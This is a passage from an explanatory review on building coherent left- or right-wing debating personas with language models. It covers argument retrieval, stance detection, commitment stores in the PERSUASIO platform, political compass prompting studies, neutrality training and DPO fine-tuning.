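| Task | 2019 election | 2023 election |
|---|---|---|
| Match the issue only | 99.9 | 93.6 |
| Match issue and author, with author profiles attached to the arguments | 89.5 | 82.3 |
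| Match issue and author, without the profiles | 21.3 | 14.9 |

When the profiles were available, most teams discarded every argument whose author did not match. Without them, even the best system barely beat an ordinary similarity search, which scored 20.2 and 13.6. These scores probably understate how well a program could recognise left and right, because the characteristics included age, gender, marital status and religious denomination. An argument about pensions may reveal its author's politics without revealing whether they are married.

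Author labels appeal to persona builders because they keep one person's arguments together, so a persona could draw on an outlook that someone presumably holds.

The *Question Time* speakers would be harder to label, though. Panellists, whose politics are often public, made 64% of the contributions, but 24% came from audience members and 12% from the moderator, whose job is to put other people's points to the panel.

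Speakers also voice claims they reject. In September 2021 the journalist Mehdi Hasan said that the official guidance until that Monday was that Afghan asylum seekers could return to Kabul safely, "which I find absurd". The annotators split the sentence in two, so the claim about Kabul is a separate argument in the database. Labelling arguments by author would assign it to Hasan's politics. A model that read it alone might place it on the right, and a persona could then retrieve it and assert something the speaker was ridiculing. A program could avoid this by checking whether the same speaker attacks the claim. Hautli-Janisz and colleagues present the example as typical of the 636 attacks speakers made on their own words, so the problem may be fairly common.

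### Searching for one side

Labels let a program filter out the wrong side before it searches. Putting the side into the search request itself, such as "find arguments against recruiting nurses from abroad", would be more flexible. But embeddings are not well suited to such requests, as the similarity of "stay free" and "stop being free" suggested earlier.

Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, gave three embedding models a claim and an instruction to find arguments that support or attack it. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the strongest of the three, 39.7% of the retrieved arguments were on the right topic but the wrong side. To see why, they deleted one word of the claim or instruction at a time and measured how much the similarity scores changed. The words of the claim accounted for about 75% of the change, and the instruction, which named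 the side, accounted for the rest.

They then fine-tuned the model on sets of a request, a correct argument and an argument from the wrong side. This cut wrong-side results to 2%, but it also made the model worse at matching the topic. On another set of arguments, the share of results that took the requested side on a different topic rose from 5.6% to 12.9%. In the more powerful models, the researchers could reduce this side effect by using more varied training examples, including arguments that a language model had rewritten to take the opposite side.

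A common way to improve search results is to have a second model read each result alongside the request and reorder the list. This barely helped the original model, whose share of wrong-side results fell to 38.5%. Adding it to the tuned model undid most of the gain from tuning, raising the share back up to 35.3%.

A neutral request can also produce one-sided results. In *Beyond Relevance*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) searched collections with equal numbers of documents from each side. When the request did not specify a side, the top result supported the claim about 58% of the time. In searches for news, every retriever they tested returned right-wing outlets more often than left-wing ones. These retrievers are now old, but these results are a reason to check a persona's arguments for unrequested bias.

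Such errors can carry over into what a model writes. In a test with 30 examples, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write essays for or against a claim and measured how well the tone of each essay matched its assigned side. The correlation was 0.16 when the model had no retrieved text, −0.02 with ordinary retrieval and 0.39 when the researchers supplied documents from the correct side. The exact numbers mean little because the sample was small and tone is only a rough guide to stance. Still, arguments from the wrong side may be worse for a persona than no arguments.

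Language models are better than embeddings at reading stance, but they make a characteristic mistake. *PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026) took 762 short opinions on 100 topics from the debating site Kialo and used GPT-4o to expand each into five longer arguments in the style of Reddit comments. In one test, a model read a paragraph combining several of these arguments and judged whether most were for or against the proposition. GPT-4o was right 76.4% of the time, the best result among 12 models, compared with 85.6% for people.

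All 12 models failed on the same 34 of the 500 paragraphs. In 20 of those, the text conceded a point to the other side before rejecting it. For example, some arguments for legalising cannabis admitted health risks before describing the benefits of ending the black market, and models often classified these paragraphs as opposed to legalisation. Nie and colleagues counted concessions only in the paragraphs that every model got wrong, so we don't know how often concessions cause mistakes overall. They also used text written by a model, which may concede points more often than people do.

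Politicians on television often concede points. The *Question Time* database partly avoids this problem by splitting speech into small units, so that a concession and its rebuttal can be scored separately. But the concession then becomes an argument that a persona can retrieve without its rebuttal, much like Hasan's remark about Kabul.

### One scale, one country, eighteen months

The episodes covered Brexit and the government's handling of the pandemic, and neither fits neatly on a line from left to right. Brexit divided both main parties, so a left-wing case for leaving the EU may get a middling score, or a right-wing one because it resembles right-wing arguments for leaving. The two Swiss axes would capture some of this. The human comparisons could not have revealed the problem, because people judged only left versus right and the Bradley-Terry model places all items on a single line.

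The scores also reflect a particular place and time. Everyone who checked them lived in the UK and had some higher education. A defence of tax-funded health care that sounds moderate to them might sound left-wing to an American. The last episode is from November 2021, so the database has nothing on Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine or any later dispute. In the Swiss competition, retrieval got worse between the 2019 and 2023 elections even when systems only had to match the issue, and Falk and colleagues attribute this mainly to new topics.

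Arguments with nearly equal scores can still contradict each other, as the two about foreign nurses did, and more data would not solve this. The attack links rarely help because annotators marked so few of them between speakers. SmartVote's data records whether each author is for or against each proposal on a fixed list. If the *Question Time* database did the same for its arguments, a program could spot two on opposite sides of the same proposal, even if the speakers appeared a year apart and never answered each other.

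## How does retrieval turn arguments into a persona, and does it help?

PERSUASIO, the debating platform in the August paper by Robinson and colleagues, builds its personas from the *Question Time* database. In their test, adding retrieval made all three language models more persuasive to readers, but two of them did worse at winning debates. The test did not measure whether the personas were coherent.

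### From five claims to a character

To produce a left-wing debater, the platform first filters the database. It keeps an argument only if it is a claim (rather than, for example, a question), its average position score is between 20 and 40, and its scores have a standard deviation of at most 10, meaning the scoring models roughly agreed. It also drops any argument that the 12-model ensemble labelled non-political more than a quarter of the time. For a right-wing debater, the average position score must be between 60 and 80.

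These filters exclude the centre and both ends of the scale, and the limit on spread probably removes many arguments whose side is unclear, such as a left-wing case for Brexit. The persona should therefore contain fewer arguments from the wrong side, but it is also likely to be more conventional.

Next, the platform searches the remaining arguments. Its query is the debate topic if the debater speaks first, or the opponent's opening claim if the debater speaks second. The platform ranks the arguments by cosine similarity to the query and keeps the top five.

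A language model then writes the persona. It receives the five claims, both as the speakers said them and as the annotators rewrote them, and fills in the template of values, policy positions, trusted figures and so on. Robinson and colleagues instructed it to use the claims as a guide without copying them, and to update them, because the claims come from 2020 and 2021 and the debates were set in 2025. The model might therefore replace an argument about the pandemic with one it treats as the 2025 equivalent.

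This step weakens one advantage of starting from arguments. Anyone can still read the five claims, but the template also requires which newspapers the character reads and what makes them angry, and the claims are unlikely to include either. The model has to make these details up, presumably from the same general idea of a left-wing Briton that it would have used with a one-line prompt.

The platform turns the completed template into a block of text and puts it at the start of every later prompt that asks the model to write something. It adds instructions to stay in character, use British English and keep the character's beliefs consistent.

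The platform continues to retrieve arguments during the debate, now also using the links in the database. When the debater needs a rebuttal, the platform looks for arguments recorded as attacks, and when the debater needs a reason, it looks for arguments recorded as support. The model receives these as examples. Attacks between different speakers are rare in the database, so the search for rebuttals may often find little of use.

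All of this is added to a multi-agent system, in which separate model calls handle different steps of writing a reply. One call labels each of the opponent's sentences, and the platform looks up which kinds of reply the rules allow. Further calls write three candidate sentences of each kind, and another picks the one to five most persuasive. A last stage removes repetition. The simplest version of the platform, the base version, writes the whole reply in one call.

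### Moves and commitments

*Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* (Prakken, 2006) reviews the rules that philosophers and computer scientists had proposed for debates in which each side tries to persuade the other. PERSUASIO adapts Prakken's general scheme.

In Prakken's running example, Paul claims that his car is safe. Olga asks why, and he says it has an airbag. She concedes that it does but claims that the car is not safe, since newspapers have reported airbags going off without cause. Paul concedes that the newspapers reported this but replies that they are unreliable on technology. Olga then points out that the car has a very high top speed, and Paul retracts his claim.

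The scheme has six moves, in which p stands for any proposition and S for a set of reasons.

| Move | What the speaker does | Effect on the speaker's commitments | Typical replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| claim p | asserts p | adds p | ask why, claim the opposite, concede p |
| why p | asks for reasons for p | none | give reasons, retract p |
| p since S | gives reasons for p | adds the reasons | challenge or concede one of the reasons |
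| concede p | accepts p | adds p | none |
| retract p | withdraws p | removes p | none |
| question p | asks for the other side's view of p | none | claim p, claim the opposite, retract p |

These effects accumulate in the commitment store. When the car debate ends, Olga's store contains her claim that the car is not safe and her two reasons for it, but also the claim that the car has an airbag, which supports Paul's side. The store is still consistent, because an airbag does not guarantee that a car is safe. A persona can likewise admit that its policy has a drawback without contradicting itself, if its reasons are defeasible.

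Commitments are public and need not match what the speaker believes. Prakken gives the example of a defendant who maintains his innocence while knowing he is guilty. Commitment stores are therefore convenient for language models, since we can record the assertions a model outputs without settling whether it believes anything.

A commitment store can enforce consistency in two main ways. One rule that Prakken describes requires every move to leave the speaker's commitments consistent. The other, from a system Mackenzie published in 1979, lets a contradiction stand until the opponent demands that the speaker resolve it, and the speaker must then retract something.

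Suppose a left-wing persona has claimed that hospitals should recruit more nurses from abroad (argument B in the earlier health example) and now tries to claim that they should limit foreign recruitment (argument C). The first rule would block C until the persona retracted B, while the second would allow C and leave the opponent to notice the contradiction. The first rule is better for a persona that must never contradict itself, but the second is closer to how people argue and gives a student practising debate a contradiction to spot.

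Mackenzie's system allows a demand for resolution only when a contradiction follows in a single step, to allow for the limits of human reasoning. A persona that promised tax cuts, higher spending and less borrowing might therefore not have to resolve the conflict, which appears only after someone does the arithmetic.

PERSUASIO's published procedure includes neither rule. When a debater makes a claim, a language model checks whether the store already contains it or something similar in meaning, and the platform adds it if not. No step checks whether the new claim contradicts an old one. The prompts include an instruction for the model to stay coherent with its commitments, which makes consistency more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

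The duplicate check could even hide a contradiction. "Hospitals should recruit more nurses from abroad" and "hospitals should recruit fewer nurses from abroad" are similar in most respects. If the model doing the check counted them as similar, the platform would discard the second claim and the store would look consistent. A capable model would probably avoid this mistake most of the time, but the criterion of being "already in or semantically similar to" the store doesn't rule it out.

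The store fully serves one purpose, which is to determine who wins. A debater loses by conceding the opponent's opening claim or retracting their own.

### Checking the claims before using them

Because the platform does not check the five retrieved claims for conflicts, argument A (raise taxes to pay for the health service) could go into the persona with both B and C, even though B and C conflict. The model writing the persona might drop one of them or write a compromise, but the procedure does not require it to.

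A program could add the missing check in the following way, which is an illustration and not part of PERSUASIO. Let R be a shortlist of arguments that pass the filter, r(a) the relevance of argument a, and k the largest number of arguments the persona should have. The program then chooses the set S that solves

maximise Σ r(a) over all a in S,
where S ⊆ R, |S| ≤ k, and no member of S attacks another.

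Suppose the relevance scores are 0.80 for A, 0.78 for B and 0.75 for C, and k is 3.

| Set | Total relevance | Free of internal attacks? |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2.33 | no, B and C conflict |
| A, B | 1.58 | yes |
| A, C | 1.55 | yes |
| B, C | 1.53 | no |

Single arguments score 0.80 at most, so the program picks A and B. Ordinary retrieval would have returned all three.

The shortlist should be longer than the final set, so that the program can replace whatever it rejects. A shortlist of 50 arguments contains 2,118,760 sets of five, which a computer can check quickly. Going down the list and skipping anything that conflicts with an earlier choice would be faster and would also give A and B here, but it can miss a better set. If the top argument scored 0.80 and conflicted with two others that scored 0.78 and 0.77 and were compatible with each other, this method would keep the first and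 reject the other two.

Finding the attacks between arguments is harder than choosing the set. The database records so few that a language model would have to read each pair of arguments and judge whether they conflict. A shortlist of 50 has 1,225 pairs, which is manageable because the platform builds each persona only once per debate. The same model could then read the final five arguments together and look for conflicts that involve three or more of them.

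The example also shows that choosing by relevance can settle a persona's view on a major issue arbitrarily. A gap of 0.03 between B and C decides whether the persona wants more immigration or less, and a slightly different search request could reverse the result. A ranking of values would give the program a better reason to prefer one consistent set to another.

### The debates

Robinson and colleagues tested three language models (GPT-4o, Grok-3 and Mistral Medium), each in a base, a multi-agent and a retrieval version, and recruited 13 computer science undergraduates from the University of Liverpool. These 22 debaters held 192 debates: 144 between two models, 36 between a student and a model, and 12 between two students. In every debate, one side argued from the left and the other from the right on "the trade-offs of government intervention across healthcare, immigration, and welfare".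 A debate counted as a draw if it had no winner after 40 turns or, when a student took part, after 30 minutes.

The researchers then fitted two Bradley-Terry rankings. The "logical" ranking comes from who won the debates. The "subjective" ranking comes from 9,702 judgements by 3,234 crowdworkers in the UK. They read pairs of four-turn excerpts from different debates and judged which of two speakers on the same side was more persuasive.

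In the subjective ranking, the nine model versions took the first nine places. In the logical ranking, a student came first and the models ranged from second to fourteenth. The paper's text puts six humans in the logical top ten, but its rankings table lists only five. The next table gives each version's subjective rank followed by its logical rank.

| Model | Base | Multi-agent | Multi-agent with retrieval |
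|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3 / 4 | 5 / 11 | 1 / 13 |
| Grok-3 | 9 / 12 | 4 / 3 | 2 / 14 |
| Mistral Medium | 8 / 2 | 7 / 8 | 6 / 5 |

The versions in the last two columns differ only in retrieval, so comparing them is the fairest way to judge it. Retrieval improved all three subjective ranks. The paper also rates each debater's strength from 0 (weakest) to 1 (strongest), and on this scale the subjective gains ranged from 0.07 to 0.14. Logical strength fell by 0.21 for Grok-3 and 0.08 for GPT-4o, and rose by 0.05 for Mistral Medium.

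Robinson and colleagues conclude that both the multi-agent system and retrieval make a debater sound more persuasive without reliably making it argue better. The table supports this for retrieval, but less well for the multi-agent system, since readers found GPT-4o slightly less persuasive in the multi-agent version than in the base version.

It is also unclear which part of retrieval made the difference. The retrieval versions had both a persona built from arguments and examples of attacks and supports during the debate, so the persona might explain all of the difference or none of it. A version with the persona but without the examples would have shown how much the persona contributed.

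The test also covered fewer sets of arguments than the number of debates suggests. Every debate had the same topic, and the same search request always returns the same results. The left-wing personas that spoke first were therefore presumably all built from one set of five claims, and the right-wing personas that spoke first from another. If either set was unusually good or contradictory, that would have affected many debates.

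### Winning by not giving way

The logical ranking is a questionable measure of logic. PERSUASIO has no independent judge. Each model decides for itself whether it has made a concession or retraction that loses the debate, so a model that never gives way cannot lose, however bad its arguments are. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that some models may be more willing to concede than others and that a neutral judge might produce different results.

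The way the multi-agent system handles concessions could also matter here. Whenever the rules allow a concession, one of its calls drafts three, and another call may select one of them. This should be uncommon because the instructions rank concessions as the least persuasive kind of move, but selecting a concession even once can end the debate. The base version has no such step, so some of the difference between versions might come from how often each one happened to concede.

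The platform also has to recognise the moves correctly. The three models scored about 0.60 to 0.62 in macro F1 when sorting 60 test sentences into the six moves. Much of the error came from confusing "why" with "question", which rarely affects who wins. When the researchers left out both categories, GPT-4o's score rose to around 0.75. That is still low, because mistaking an ordinary remark for a concession could decide the result.

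The students' logical ranks rest on very little data. Based on the debate counts, each student took part in fewer than five debates on average (the paper gives about six), while each model version took part in about 36. Mistral Medium never debated a student, so its base version's second place comes entirely from debates against other models. Some students also said they were unfamiliar with the difference between left-wing and right-wing positions, which makes them an odd standard for political debaters.

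The subjective ranking looks more solid. Individual crowdworkers agreed only weakly (alpha = 0.188), but the rankings from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning crowdworkers were all close to the overall one. The right-leaning group's ranking was somewhat closer to the logical ranking than the other groups' rankings, but this group had only 447 members, and Robinson and colleagues advise caution about the finding.

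Neither ranking was tested for significance. The two rankings disagree on the order of 38% of debater pairs, compared with about half for unrelated rankings. With so few debates per student, some of that disagreement is probably noise. A ranking that depends on who concedes is weak evidence for the paper's suggestion that language models are inherently short-sighted reasoners. The models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may argue and concede quite differently.

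For persona builders, the larger problem is that neither ranking measures ideological coherence. A persona could defend the health service on one principle and attack immigration on the opposite one without losing a debate, as long as it never withdrew its opening claim. Readers would probably miss the contradiction too, because they saw only four turns at a time. A better test would count the contradictions in each debater's commitment store at the end of a debate. Robinson and colleagues have released their transcripts, so someone could reconstruct the stores for this test without running new debates.

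### Do models follow the arguments they retrieve?

Even a consistent set of arguments is of limited use if the model ignores it. *Overview of Touché 2025* (Kiesel, Çöltekin and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which programs argued against a simulated user for up to five turns, with access to about 300,000 arguments. The collection lists one claim that each argument supports and one that it attacks. A program can therefore compare the user's statement with the attacked claims to find counterarguments, which avoids some of the difficulty that embeddings have with requests for one side of a debate.

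The organisers assessed each reply on four criteria. It had to contain at least one attack or defence, and no more than one of each. A reader had to be able to deduce it from the retrieved arguments. It had to fit the conversation while opposing the user, and it had to be clear. The table shows how five of the eight systems did on the second and third criteria, with each system's average over all four in the last column.

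| System | Deducible from the retrieved arguments | Fits the conversation and opposes the user | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (winner) | 17% | 82% | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26% | 74% | 0.65 |
| Baseline without a language model | 100% | 32% | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 87% | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o | 2% | 86% | 0.42 |

The baseline returned the top search result word for word, so it was perfectly faithful to the collection but often irrelevant. The language models' arguments were more relevant but less faithful, even though the prompt told the models to rely strictly on the evidence provided.

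Deducibility is a demanding standard. A reply that added its own example to a retrieved argument would fail, even though a persona is supposed to say things that are not in its sources. Still, GPT-4o, which is one of the models in PERSUASIO, passed on only 2% of its replies here. Even with a consistent set of arguments in the prompt, a model can evidently say a great deal that isn't in the set, and any of it could conflict with the rest.

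Checking the output with another language model may not solve this. The competition also had a round for automatic judges, and none of them beat a trivial judge that passed every reply on every criterion. The trivial judge had an average F1 of 0.67, and the best of the others had 0.64.

Miyaguchi and Johnston (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at Touché*, examined six language models they had entered as judges. The six agreed strongly with one another, especially those from the same company, but much less with the official labels. The gap between these two levels of agreement was widest on whether a reply followed from the retrieved arguments.

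In one of their examples, the simulated user said that photographs from space confirm that the Earth is round, and GPT-4.1 was supposed to argue against this. One of the arguments it retrieved was that such photographs show the Earth is not flat, which is the user's own point. Its reply questioned whether photographs were enough, then offered further evidence that the Earth is round. The official annotators failed the reply on all four criteria because it had taken the user's side, but all six model judges passed it on all four.

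A model may be more likely to stay on its assigned side when both sides are respectable than when it has to defend a flat Earth. Still, the flat-Earth example shows that several model judges can all miss a change of sides. PERSUASIO relies on model calls to detect similar claims, concessions and retractions, so such errors could affect its commitment stores. According to *Overview of Touché 2026* (2026), the organisers did not include the debating task the following year, so the competition has no results for newer models.

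Other evidence suggests that checking the output can help if the check is more specific. In *R-Debater*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a system for Chinese competitive debating that retrieves from 1,000 past debates, and tested it on 32 others. After the system writes a draft, another model call checks whether the draft keeps to the assigned side, is relevant and uses suitable forms of argument. If the draft fails, a further call rewrites it using the criticism, and this repeats until a draft passes.

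They compared the full system with the same language models without retrieval, and with plain retrieval, which only adds text to the prompt. An automatic measure scored each speech on facts and on logic, which included staying on the assigned side and avoiding contradictions. Plain retrieval raised the factual scores from about 0.2 to about 0.6. The logic score hardly changed for GPT-4o (0.940 to 0.939), rose for DeepSeek-V3 (0.877 to 0.927) and fell slightly for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (0.971 to 0.960). The full system scored between 0.985 and 0.997 on logic with all three models.

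Twenty members of a university debating association also chose their favourite from four speeches. They chose the full system's speech 76% of the time and never chose the speech from plain retrieval. The exact percentages are consistent with a total of 38 choices, or a multiple of 38, so the sample may have been small.

The check-and-revise loop was one of several parts that contributed to the logic score. When Li and colleagues removed what appears to be this loop from a version that used GPT-4o mini, the score fell from 0.954 to 0.917. It fell to 0.875 without the part that looks for flaws in the opponent's reasoning, and to 0.683 without the part that labels retrieved speeches by their form of argument. None of the debaters had a political persona, so they only had to stay on one side of one motion. But the results suggest that retrieved text mostly improves the content of a model's arguments,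 and that keeping the model consistent takes additional work.

### Retrieving from a group of like-minded people

PERSUASIO groups arguments that have similar scores on one scale. Drumm and Poon (2026), in *Orchestrating Large Language Models to Construct Interpretable Opinion Spaces*, use many scales at once. They collected 48,105 comments about US tariffs, posted on five Reddit forums between March and August 2025. They then had Gemini 3 Flash score a sample of 3,000 on about 40 features, including left-right ideology, authoritarian attitudes, basic values and particular arguments about trade.

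A program then sorted the comments into groups. It compared each pair of comments using the Gower distance, which divides the difference on each feature by that feature's range and averages the results. For example, scores of −1 and 0 on a feature that runs from −1 to 1 differ by half the range, so that feature contributes 0.5 to the average. The program picked a few real comments as centres, assigned every other comment to the nearest one, and looked for the centres that gave the tightest groups. Five groups fitted the data best, and a language model suggested names for them.

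| Group | Share of comments | Typical view |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt Policy Opponents | 41.5% | against tariffs, often dismissively and without specific reasons |
| Skeptical Observers | 35.9% | neutral or ambivalent, and tired of politics |
| Trade War Realists | 10.4% | against tariffs because other countries will retaliate |
| Consumer Price Critics | 9.4% | against tariffs because prices will rise |
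| Nationalist Proponents | 2.8% | for tariffs, as a matter of economic sovereignty |

A user writes a post and picks a group. The program retrieves comments from that group that are relevant to the post, marking down any that are too similar to those already chosen. A language model then uses the retrieved comments to write a reply that fits the group's outlook.

This has a clear advantage over a left-right band. Trade War Realists and Consumer Price Critics take the same stance for different reasons, and a filter on position scores would probably mix them together. The imagined voter in the first example needed those reasons kept apart. The method can also represent people who have an opinion but almost no argument for it. They are the largest group in the data, and a database of television debate is likely to underrepresent them.

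But the groups don't guarantee consistency. Two comments can be close on average across 40 features and still contradict each other on one, and the method doesn't record which comments attack which. Small groups also provide little to retrieve. The Nationalist Proponents account for only about 84 of the 3,000 comments, so a persona built from them may have to repeat itself.

In Drumm and Poon's initial tests, people found it hard to tell generated comments from real ones, but a single convincing comment is much easier to produce than a persona that can argue for half an hour. They say a systematic evaluation is still under way. Their scoring looks reasonably reliable, since the model and a human annotator disagreed on less than 9.7% of scores, compared with just under 10.3% for two humans.

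The groups are also specific to one topic. A program can't determine someone's views on immigration or health care from the fact that they oppose tariffs because of prices. Reddit accounts could in principle link opinions across topics, because the same person often comments on many subjects. Drumm and Poon kept no personally identifiable information and analysed only groups. This protects the commenters, but it also means the data can't be used to find which opinions the same person holds.

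## Is it enough to tell the model its politics, or must it be trained in?

PERSUASIO tells the model its politics in the prompt. This requires no further training, and a designer can replace one persona with another in seconds. But developers train chatbots not to take sides, and a page of text may not outweigh that training. The alternative is to fine-tune a partisan model. So far, it seems that a prompt can move a model, especially a large one, a long way to the left or right, and that fine-tuning can push small models further apart politically. We know much less about whether either method gives a persona a coherent outlook.

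### Two words in a prompt

The Political Compass Test is an online questionnaire with 62 statements, such as "Protectionism is sometimes necessary in trade." Respondents rate each one on a four-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". The answers produce two scores from −10 to 10, one economic (left to right) and one social (libertarian to authoritarian).

Bernardelle and colleagues (2024) had four small models (7 or 8 billion parameters) take this test as each of their 200,000 PersonaHub characters, with and without the added words "right authoritarian" or "left libertarian". In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with what appear to be the same four models, plus three large ones (70 or 72 billion parameters), and collected more than 260 million answers.

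With no political words added, most personas landed in the left-libertarian quarter of the map. Personas from larger models covered more of the map. Coverage rose from 35% to 49% between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, and from 14% to 37% between the smaller and larger versions of Qwen 2.5. The next table shows how far the added words moved the average persona. Positive numbers mean a move to the right or towards authoritarianism.

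| Model | "Right authoritarian": economic / social | "Left libertarian": economic / social |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +1.42 / +2.66 | +0.68 / −1.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +4.52 / +3.71 | −0.74 / −0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +1.59 / +1.36 | +2.83 / −0.40 |
| Zephyr 7B | +1.82 / +1.83 | +1.12 / −1.09 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +4.67 / +7.18 | −1.02 / −1.90 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +5.20 / +6.87 | −0.90 / −1.89 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | +5.55 / +6.88 | −1.77 / −2.35 |

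The right-authoritarian cue worked on every model. The left-libertarian cue mostly had smaller effects, and it moved three of the four small models to the right on economics. Part of the difference is probably that most personas started out on the left-libertarian side, so they had less room to move further that way. But that can't explain why Qwen's small model moved 2.8 points the wrong way. It may have associated "libertarian" with free markets, as many Americans do.

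The results for small models also depend heavily on the set-up. In the 2024 study, the left-libertarian cue moved Mistral and Zephyr about two points to the left on economics and barely moved the other two. In the later study, each of the four models shifted in the opposite direction. The researchers had cleaned up the persona descriptions between the studies, but it's unclear whether that caused the reversal. Even rewording the instructions moved Mistral's average persona by 1.5 points on the social axis, and Llama 3.1 70B's by about 0.5.

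The larger model in each family generally followed the cues more strongly. Bernardelle and colleagues advise against treating this as a general law, because they tested few families and the large models may have had different post-training. A small trial with GPT-5.1, a commercial model, showed a similar pattern.

Details that aren't explicitly political also matter. Personas with a business background tended to be further right on economics than the average persona, and those connected with history tended to be further left. The differences came mostly from responses to a few statements, such as those about regulating corporations or selling drinking water. This suggests that a model told only a character's job will add political opinions to match. But some descriptions stated the persona's politics outright (for example, "a socialist historian"), so the study can't isolate the effect of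 the job.

### What the compass leaves out

These experiments show that a short prompt can shift a model's answers in roughly a chosen direction. Respondents don't give reasons on the test, so the inconsistent voter from the first example could get an ordinary left-wing score. Adding up the answers also hides inconsistency, because a persona that gives strongly left-wing answers to half the economic questions and strongly right-wing answers to the other half can get the same economic score as a moderate.

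In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) points out that the test also forces a choice. A model cannot answer that there are good arguments on both sides, so we can't tell whether it leans left or merely has a default answer that the test counts as left-wing. The more serious risk for personas is that a model ticks "strongly agree" as a conservative but hedges when it has to write a conservative speech.

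The statements are also easy to find online, so the models may have seen them, along with typical answers, during training. The test is based on Western politics, and Bernardelle and colleagues ran it only in English, so the results may not apply to other countries.

### Trained to be neutral

A model may hedge because of how it was trained. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists some of the character traits the company has rewarded in training since early 2024. One is to answer so that a reader could "neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal", which conflicts with a partisan persona because such a persona has to be identifiable. Another rules out writing political propaganda.

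The conflict is only partial, because Anthropic also wants Claude to make the best case for most viewpoints when asked. Anthropic gave models 1,350 pairs of requests from opposite political sides. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 3%, but they acknowledged opposing views in 46% and 35% of their responses. Persona builders may therefore have less trouble with refusals than with characters who keep mentioning the other side's case. However, the test used single requests to 2025 models that had no persona to maintain.

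Developers also face political pressure to keep their models neutral. Fortune (2025) reports that a US executive order of July 2025 barred federal agencies from buying AI systems that sacrifice accuracy to "ideological agendas".

Tam's experiments suggest that partisan material remains in the model beneath this neutrality. Tam gave 84 unfinished sentences to Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training. The earlier version completed "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", while the post-trained version described the policy neutrally. Tam also used tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in the model's internal activity that separates Republican from Democratic text. The post-trained model's responses to the 84 prompts covered less than a quarter of the earlier version's range along this direction. But the direction was still there, and Tam concludes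 that post-training disconnected it from the model's output without removing it.

This evidence comes from one small model, and Tam found the direction in the finished version, so the earlier version's scores can't strictly be read as left or right. But the conclusion fits the compass results, where the same finished model moved 4.5 points to the right on economics when Bernardelle and colleagues told it to be right authoritarian. Its neutrality seems to be a default that a prompt can override, at least when it only has to pick an answer from a list.

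### Consistency between the two sides

In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) developed a stronger form of neutrality training. They call it political consistency training (PCT, an abbreviation other papers use for the Political Compass Test), but "consistency" here means treating the left and the right alike. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 gave a long list of harms when asked to criticise Christianity, but refused to attack Islam as a whole and criticised particular laws and movements instead.

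Their benchmark has 50 pairs of topics, such as socialism and capitalism or Obama and Reagan. A model receives matching requests about both topics in a pair, and a second model gives its answers two scores. Sentiment consistency measures whether the tone and framing are equally fair to both topics. Helpfulness consistency, despite its name, is an average of how directly and fully the model answers. A model that hedges about everything therefore scores well on sentiment consistency but badly on helpfulness consistency.

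Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on about 500 helpfulness prompts and about 500 sentiment prompts. For the helpfulness prompts, a judge model rewarded full answers and penalised hedging. For the sentiment prompts, the judge compared each answer with a left-leaning and a right-leaning sample, and gave the highest reward to answers midway between them. It then multiplied this reward by a helpfulness reward, so an empty answer earned nothing however balanced it was.

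| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (best of the other models) | 47.4% | 87.6% |

Prompting did not achieve the same result. When the researchers gave Claude models Anthropic's own instructions to be even-handed, sentiment consistency rose, but helpfulness consistency fell by about as much.

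It's unclear how this training would affect a partisan persona. A faithful left-wing answer would be close to the left-leaning sample, so it would score lower than a balanced one. Phan and colleagues also count it as a failure when a model uncritically adopts whichever side it is prompted to take, which is more or less what a persona prompt is for. But penalising hedging should make the persona more committed. Training also raised the model's score from 82% to 98% on a separate test of whether it helps both sides equally, so it might play a socialist and a conservative equally well.

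This sort of consistency does not stop a persona from contradicting itself. A model could argue for and against recruiting nurses from abroad with equal care in two conversations, then mix up the two sets of reasons while playing one character.

### Learning from pairs of answers

A developer can start training a model to be partisan with supervised fine-tuning on questions paired with partisan answers. Van Mulders and colleagues, who simulated the 2019 Flemish coalition talks in *Digital Pantheon*, argue that this isn't enough. They say the model learns to sound like the party but keeps its earlier tendency to give neutral answers, which can reappear under hostile questioning.

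They therefore added a second stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method devised by Rafael Rafailov and others. Each training example has a prompt x, a chosen answer c and a rejected answer r. The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

L = −log σ( β log [π(c | x) / π₀(c | x)] − β log [π(r | x) / π₀(r | x)] )

π(c | x) is the probability that the model gives to the whole chosen answer, and π₀(c | x) is the probability from a frozen copy made before this stage. The first ratio measures how much more likely the chosen answer has become, and the second measures the same for the rejected answer. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. A larger constant β keeps the model closer to the frozen copy. Van Mulders and colleagues set β to 0.1.

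At the start, the model and the copy are identical, so both ratios are 1, their logarithms are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. Suppose training makes the chosen answer 1,000 times more likely and the rejected answer 1,000 times less likely. (Small changes in the probability of each token can add up to this, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities.) The natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9, so the expression in brackets is 0.1 × 6.9 + 0.1 × 6.9 = 1.38, and the loss falls to about 0.22.

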